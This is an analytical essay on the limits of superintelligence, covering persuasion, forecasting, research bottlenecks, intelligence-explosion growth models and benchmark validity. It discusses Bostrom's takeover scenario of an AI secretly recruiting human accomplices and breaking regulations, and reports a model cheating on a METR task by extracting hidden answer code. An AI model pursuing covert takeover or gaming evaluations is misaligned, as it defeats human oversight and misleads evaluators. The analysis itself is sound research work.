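Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure where the limit on persuasion lies. Barak and Edelman also doubted superhuman persuasion, remarking that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that being smarter helps little. A commenter replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a dog to give up a bone, because they can distract it or offer it something it wants more. The reply is sound, and it also shows that much of people's advantage comes from having something to offer.

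Even if some people will never give in to any argument, Bostrom's takeover scenario needs only one human accomplice. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help. An AI that approached 100,000 people could expect to find ten, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. But about 99,990 people would refuse, and some of them would probably report the request, so the search would be hard to keep secret.

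### Whether people are near the ceiling in forecasting

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, makes unavoidable error easier to see. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose one team has a 60% chance of winning a match. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who knows the true chance scores 0.24 on average, so knowing the odds improves the score by only 0.01. If the true chance is 99%, the best possible average score is about 0.01, and knowing the odds improves the score by about 0.24.

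In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Daniel Reeves compared most predictions to forecasting next month's weather and expected AI to become only slightly superhuman at them. A 2010 study he co-wrote compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with very simple statistical models of American football, baseball and film revenue. The markets did only slightly better, by about 3% for sport and 6% for films.

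Alexander answered that sport is a bad guide, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On the forecasting site Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, the best human forecasters improve on naive guessing by 0.13 Brier points, against 0.04 for the markets in the sports data. Astral Codex Ten also gives three estimates, which Alexander admits are rough, of how much further AI might go. They are based on the assumption that AI will improve on the best people by as much as, respectively, markets improve on simple models, the best forecasting team improves on professional forecasters, and chess programs improve on human champions. With gains of that size, a market's 50% forecast for an event that does happen would rise to between 54% and 62%. This modest improvement would be valuable to an investor, but the forecast would still be far from certain.

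Reeves and Alexander also disagree about what a plateau in forecasting would show. Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case, because if AI levels off near the best human forecasters, the human level may be special in other skills too. Reeves thought a ceiling in forecasting would reveal little about other abilities, and compared it to noticing that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He expected AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, as it was already becoming in mathematics and programming, though he accepted persuasion as a fair test. Reeves's argument is stronger, because chance limits forecasting regardless of how human brains work, so a plateau there would not suggest one in engineering or negotiation.

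Unavoidable error also depends on what the forecaster knows. The public may give a team a 60% chance of winning a match, while someone who has heard that the opponent's star player is injured gives it 80%. A superintelligence that reads every local newspaper, or breaks into a party's private polling, would have less unavoidable error than a person who reads the national press. Better reasoning about the same information would not reduce this error.

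### How the prediction stood in 2026

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, says the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Parity would not falsify the prediction, which was about meaningfully outperforming people. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, also questioned what scores on the institute's benchmark measure. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that certifies superforecasters, complained in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that no leading AI company had accepted its invitation to a proper contest. Good Judgment's method combines the forecasts of a diverse trained group, which is close to the "teams of humans" in the prediction's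 original wording.

Narayanan (2026) defended the general framework in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*. He called it correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, the process on which Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion relies. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *At a glance*, includes new pieces from 2026 on software engineers, legal services and AI research, but none with a title about forecasting or persuasion.

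### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei is far more optimistic about what AI could do, but he also expects limits. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argued that extra intelligence is of little use where something else is scarce, just as an air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring pilots. Besides chaos, he listed physical laws, the speed of the outside world (cells grow at their own pace), missing data (particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them), and constraints from people (clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits).

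Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months, plus three months of thought for each. It takes seven and a half years. An AI that thinks fifty times faster cuts each period of thought to about two days, but the project still takes about five years. If the AI also designs better experiments and needs only four, the project takes about two years, so better judgement saves more time here than faster thought.

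Narayanan and Kapoor thought such delays would be especially long where the experiments involve people. The chess program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads. They thought societies would, and should, refuse rapid experiments on economic policy or medicine.

Amodei's own reply is that intelligence gradually "routes around" many of these obstacles. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator. He pointed to CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay came more from a missing idea than from missing data, and Amodei guessed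 that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as often. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, includes a stronger reply, that for most of his bottlenecks nobody can be confident there is no way to speed them up or get round them. This is a good reason not to treat his list as final, but it isn't evidence that such ways exist.

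How much the human constraints limit an AI depends on its goals. Amodei assumed that an AI with good values would obey the law and avoid harming people, and he set aside AIs without good values as a question about risk. Bostrom's scenario is about an AI of that kind. Regulations on clinical trials would not stop an AI willing to break them, although suppliers, police and suspicious colleagues might.

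### Which minds each limit binds

Some of these limits would apply to any superintelligence, while others depend on whether it has help and how long it can wait.

| Limit | Whom it binds | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | All minds | More precise measurements, which add only a little time |
| Chance in single events | All minds with the same information | New information |
| Physical laws | All minds | Nothing |
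| A person whom no argument will move | All minds that have only arguments to use | Payment, threats or a different person |
| Missing data | Minds short of time, and minds acting alone if they need others to collect it | New instruments, access to private records |
| Slow experiments | Minds short of time | Fewer and better experiments, accurate simulations |
| No chance to practise long plans | Minds short of time | Years of experience, accurate simulations |
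| Laws, permissions and habits | Minds acting alone | Owners, allies, or time for institutions to change |

The limits on what a mind can do alone are a problem for Bostrom's scenario, in which the system prepares in secret. An AI that works openly for a government or a large company can use that organization's laboratories, staff and legal rights, but the more people it works with, the more of them can notice what it is doing. The limits set by time matter most in a race. A system whose rivals are six months behind could not wait for long experiments to finish, as it could if it had no rival for twenty years.

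## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Whether a leading system stays ahead of its rivals depends on how fast it improves. Good concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

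Bostrom put the missing condition into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. If a system supplies all its own design effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growth in design effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Growth faster than exponential, as in Good's explosion, requires either falling recalcitrance or design effort that rises faster than intelligence.

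The formula is close to a definition, because recalcitrance is whatever value makes the two sides equal. Making predictions with it requires specifying how both quantities change as the system improves.

### The growth model

Economists usually do this with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then:

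growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant, and the growth rate is a percentage, such as 30% a year. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more labour. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once the software is four times as good, the same team improves it half as fast in percentage terms. In Bostrom's terms, *L*^λ is optimisation power and *A*^β is recalcitrance.

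With a fixed number of human researchers, *L* stays the same while *A* rises, so progress slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

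With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. All future doublings together take 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …, or about 15, times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many doublings take less than four years in total.

With β = 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops.

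The first ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first doubling takes three months, all ten take just under two years in the first case and about five years in the second, or about 7.5 and 20 times the first doubling time. A value of *r* below 1 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, but it still allows a very large improvement within a few years.

### Why progress would not become infinite

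Software can only become so efficient. As Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. They guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion after AI takes over AI research. In their model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and software can improve by a factor of ten billion, *r* drops below 1 once software is roughly fifty times better. After that, software keeps improving, but its progress no longer accelerates.

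The philosopher Toby Ord identified a separate obstacle, which is that each round of improvement takes time. In the equation, improvement is continuous, but a new model has to finish training before it can help design the next one. If that takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and twelve finite gains cannot add up to infinity. An infinite result would require rounds to shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential. He compares the equation to an exponential curve that accurately describes the early part of a process, until some limit flattens it.

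The equation also allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test improvements in sequence. Existing tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. If AI raises that limit as fast as it adds researchers, the standard result holds. If the limit rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology advances, the explosion comes later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may lead to a higher growth rate that does not keep increasing. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research.

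### Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. His main example is science, which produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet physics arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. He thought each field gets harder as it matures and that larger groups find it harder to share knowledge. These correspond to a high β and a low λ in the model.

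This is good evidence that both effects are real, but weaker evidence about automated research, because discoveries in physics do not themselves increase the number of physicists. Universities had to train each physicist for decades, so *L* grew mostly independently of *A*. The acceleration in the model comes entirely from the link between *A* and *L*, which has been weak in science.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* also relies on ideas becoming harder to find. The best-known example comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

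But the same example gives a high value of *r*. When progress is steady while research labour grows, *L*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β, so *r* equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of labour. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, and an 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, so *r* was nearly 5. That probably overstates the researchers' contribution, because chipmakers also built ever more expensive factories. Still, the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Thorstad's objection shows that β is positive, but self-sustaining acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ.

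Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure *A*. Ord points out that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program's rating rises by the same amount each year, those odds grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the shape of a performance curve cannot show whether intelligence is exploding. Ord's reply therefore removes Thorstad's evidence for slow growth, along with any evidence for fast growth that depends on a convenient scale.

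### Scarce compute

AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and better software does not increase the number of computers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Researchers could do this by thinking harder about which experiments to run, or by learning the same thing from smaller ones.

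When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however much labour is added. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important. Ten times as much labour then raises research effort by a factor of 1.8, and unlimited labour can't quite double it. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress slows whatever the value of λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

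If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but less than before. Progress then accelerates only if αλ/β > 1, where α is labour's share of the contribution to research. If α is 0.5, the accelerating case above (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) slows down instead, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

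Another version of the analysis allowed for the growing size of the leading models. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as those models, the key quantity is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and each one became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result would rule out an explosion.

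The two results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They note that if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The data therefore cannot settle the question. The more useful finding is that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

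There is some evidence that improvements to AI often depend on having larger computers. In a 2025 study of progress in language models from 2012 to 2023, Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency. Changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. If most good ideas pay off only on larger computers, a system stuck with its existing computers would benefit from few of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers looked for ideas that work at large scale because their companies kept buying more compute. Researchers who expected no more compute might have found different ideas.

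Compute can also grow, because AI can earn money to buy more computers and can help design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of feedback. In one simulation, AI did all software research and only 5% of research in other fields, and growth became infinite within six years. These wider feedback loops make an explosion easier to reach, but they would be harder to keep secret than a change to a program because they involve factories, suppliers and customers.

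### The published estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from past progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimated *r* and compared the result with estimates by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

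| Source | Main evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
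| Forethought | Growth of software quality and research inputs | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. They also understate the uncertainty, because the estimates don't all treat compute the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that is labour's share, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63.

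Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already allows for scarce compute, and it depends heavily on judgement. They began with 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because more efficient training also makes models more capable. They raised this to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the supply of experiments is limited, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software matures. Without the doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6.

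They also estimated how large an explosion would be, assuming AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Bostrom had thought progress might be considerably faster, with the step from human-level AI to superintelligence taking only days or weeks.

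Tadepalli questioned an assumption behind most of these estimates, that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do at first. For an explosion to happen in this model, AI has to take over those tasks quickly enough that people don't hold up the rest of the work. It also has to become more efficient quickly enough that a fixed stock of computers isn't spread too thinly over the growing number of tasks.

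The first condition requires a return above 1. The estimate was well above that, at 3.45, though the range ran from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for the second condition is the 1.07 in the table. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The biggest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

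Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would currently have to improve research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They multiplied three numbers: the return to research, the extra research that more capable AI makes possible, and the extra capability that better software brings. The acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put the third number at about 6.5. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimated that each point had recently raised it by about 9%, based on Anthropic engineers' own estimates, and concluded that the feedback was not yet strong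 enough but was getting stronger.

This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the recent figure. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and a co-author, Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

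### Better software and other abilities

None of these models contains a term for strategy or persuasion. *A* usually measures efficiency, so a thousandfold increase means the same computers can do a thousand times as much AI work of the same quality. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited compute would let current kinds of AI excel at tasks where no program can score the answers reliably.

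Cunningham and colleagues built this doubt into one version of their model. They separated narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. In this version, whether software progress accelerates depends only on the narrow capabilities, so an AI could improve its own software faster and faster while its broad capabilities barely changed. They expect the first rapid gains in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

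How much an AI's strategy or persuasion would improve depends on how strongly each responds to better software. Suppose an AI's skill at negotiation, on some agreed scale, grows in proportion to *A*^0.1. A thousandfold improvement in software would only double that skill. If the exponent were 0.5, the same improvement would make the AI about 32 times as skilled. The exponent could also shrink as the software improved, for instance if training a better negotiator required records of real negotiations that nobody had collected. Nobody has published an estimate of the exponent for strategy or persuasion.

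AI research could itself raise the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would make it easier to acquire skills for which data are scarce, as Bostrom's indirect reach would require.

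## Whether test scores predict other abilities and real work

The growth models don't show how much better an AI would get at strategy or persuasion as its software improved. But researchers have scored many AI models on many benchmarks, so they can at least check whether different abilities improve together.

### How factor analysis finds a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a method of looking for a few dimensions that account for most of the variation in many scores.

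Suppose there are five tests, and the scores on any two of them have a correlation of 0.7. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 5. The method then looks for the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Since the five tests are interchangeable here, the best weights are equal, at 1/√5 each. The variance of the weighted sum is:

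(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.7) / 5 = 3.8

The 5 × 1 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 20 × 0.7 from the ten pairs of tests, each counted twice. The first factor therefore accounts for 3.8/5, or 76%, of the variance, and the other four for 6% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each of the five factors would account for 20%, and there would be no general factor.

Statisticians call this version principal component analysis. Strict factor analysis first removes the part of each score that no other test shares, and would give 70% here.

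A general factor shows that systems that score high on one test tend to score high on the others, but not why. It also only describes how systems compare with one another, so a model that ranks first on every test could still negotiate worse than an average lawyer.

### The general factor in AI models

The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

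This agreement led Epoch AI to combine 39 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It places each model's capability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with many benchmarks of its own.

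Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall index score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for other factors after the first, which accounted for about half the variance. Only one stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at interpreting images and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

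Other researchers also find that models scoring well on one test tend to score well on others, but they disagree about how many underlying factors explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found strong positive correlations between scores on 14 benchmarks across 39 models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

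Epoch AI described two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all by working on each one. Epoch AI took the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

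### Shared causes and missing tests

Scale and training can make unrelated abilities look related, much as vocabulary and shoe size are correlated among children because both increase with age. Suppose coding and negotiation are separate skills, but each generation of models is larger and has more training in both. If 70% of the variance on each test comes from the generation and 30% from causes specific to that test, the two tests have a correlation of 0.7. Among models released within a few months, the variance from the generation might be only a tenth as large. The correlation would then fall to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30), or about 0.19.

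Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own data. Some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that many years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

David Chalmers argues that systems that get better at programming will also get better at the reasoning abilities that correlate with it, so the cause of the correlation matters to his argument. If the correlation is contingent, an AI that improved only its programming ability would not get better at negotiating. Researchers could test this by training a model further on programming alone and measuring whether it negotiates better. Correlations among existing models cannot show whether improving one ability improves the other, and they may not hold for a superintelligence that had redesigned itself.

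Another problem is that the data rarely include tests of persuasion or long-range strategy. Epoch AI has said it would like to include more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, one of the broadest comparisons so far. To keep the work manageable, they left out any benchmark that needed human judges or more than one exchange with the model. Realistic tests of persuasion usually need both, as do tests of long plans against human opponents. Without adding persuasion tests, nobody can tell how well a general factor in such data would predict persuasion.

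### Construct validity

A test with "reasoning" or "strategy" in its name may measure something else. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, meaning how well each one measures what it claims to. They searched about 46,000 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts examined the benchmarks that met the review's criteria.

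About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About half (53%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The other benchmarks may do so too, but their papers didn't show it.

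Bean and colleagues point out that examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy when they write a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. A high score on that exam would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers.

Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure by comparing how models rank on them. Models' rankings on two reasoning benchmarks were about as similar as their rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. If the reasoning benchmarks measured reasoning, the first pair should have been more similar. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Tests with free-form answers graded by another language model formed a fairly distinct group.

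Some benchmarks also seemed to measure something other than what their labels claimed. In one example from a widely used test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings on this test were more like those on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests.

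Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing subjects. A strong general factor makes any two subjects hard to tell apart, so their result can't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. It still shows that a high score on a benchmark labeled as a test of strategy is weak evidence of strategic skill until someone has compared the benchmark with other measures of strategy.

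### The time horizon

METR measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, which avoids the need to define intelligence or reasoning. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

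A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, not the model's chance of success at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

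A model's horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon for 50%. On a curve with that slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would complete 8-hour tasks 80% of the time and 400-hour tasks about 12% of the time.

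The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for the model. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

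It then added longer tasks for a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

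The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two workers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

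Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

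METR also notes that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score the results. The people it timed were new to each project, so they were slower than an experienced employee would be. METR expects time horizons in different kinds of work to differ by factors of hundreds or more. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that AI companies train their models on these kinds of task, so progress on them may not carry over to other work. The time horizon is good evidence of very fast progress in well-specified technical work, but it can't show how well a model would plan a two-year political campaign.

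### From passing tests to finished software

Software is a good field for comparing test scores with real work, because the same code can be run through automated tests and reviewed by the people who would have to use it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to check each proposed fix. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

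METR adjusted this figure for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

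The models may still be capable of acceptable work, since each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, and it had improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so progress extended beyond what the automated tests measured. OpenAI has pointed out that some tests also reject correct solutions, because they were written to check one particular change. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked.

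The gap may be larger for the varied work that employees assign. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on benchmarks with those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from capability index scores, and employees may assign tasks that nobody could complete. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

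Faster coding also does not produce a proportional increase in software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes no faster, then writing code 2.8 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fitting it into the product.

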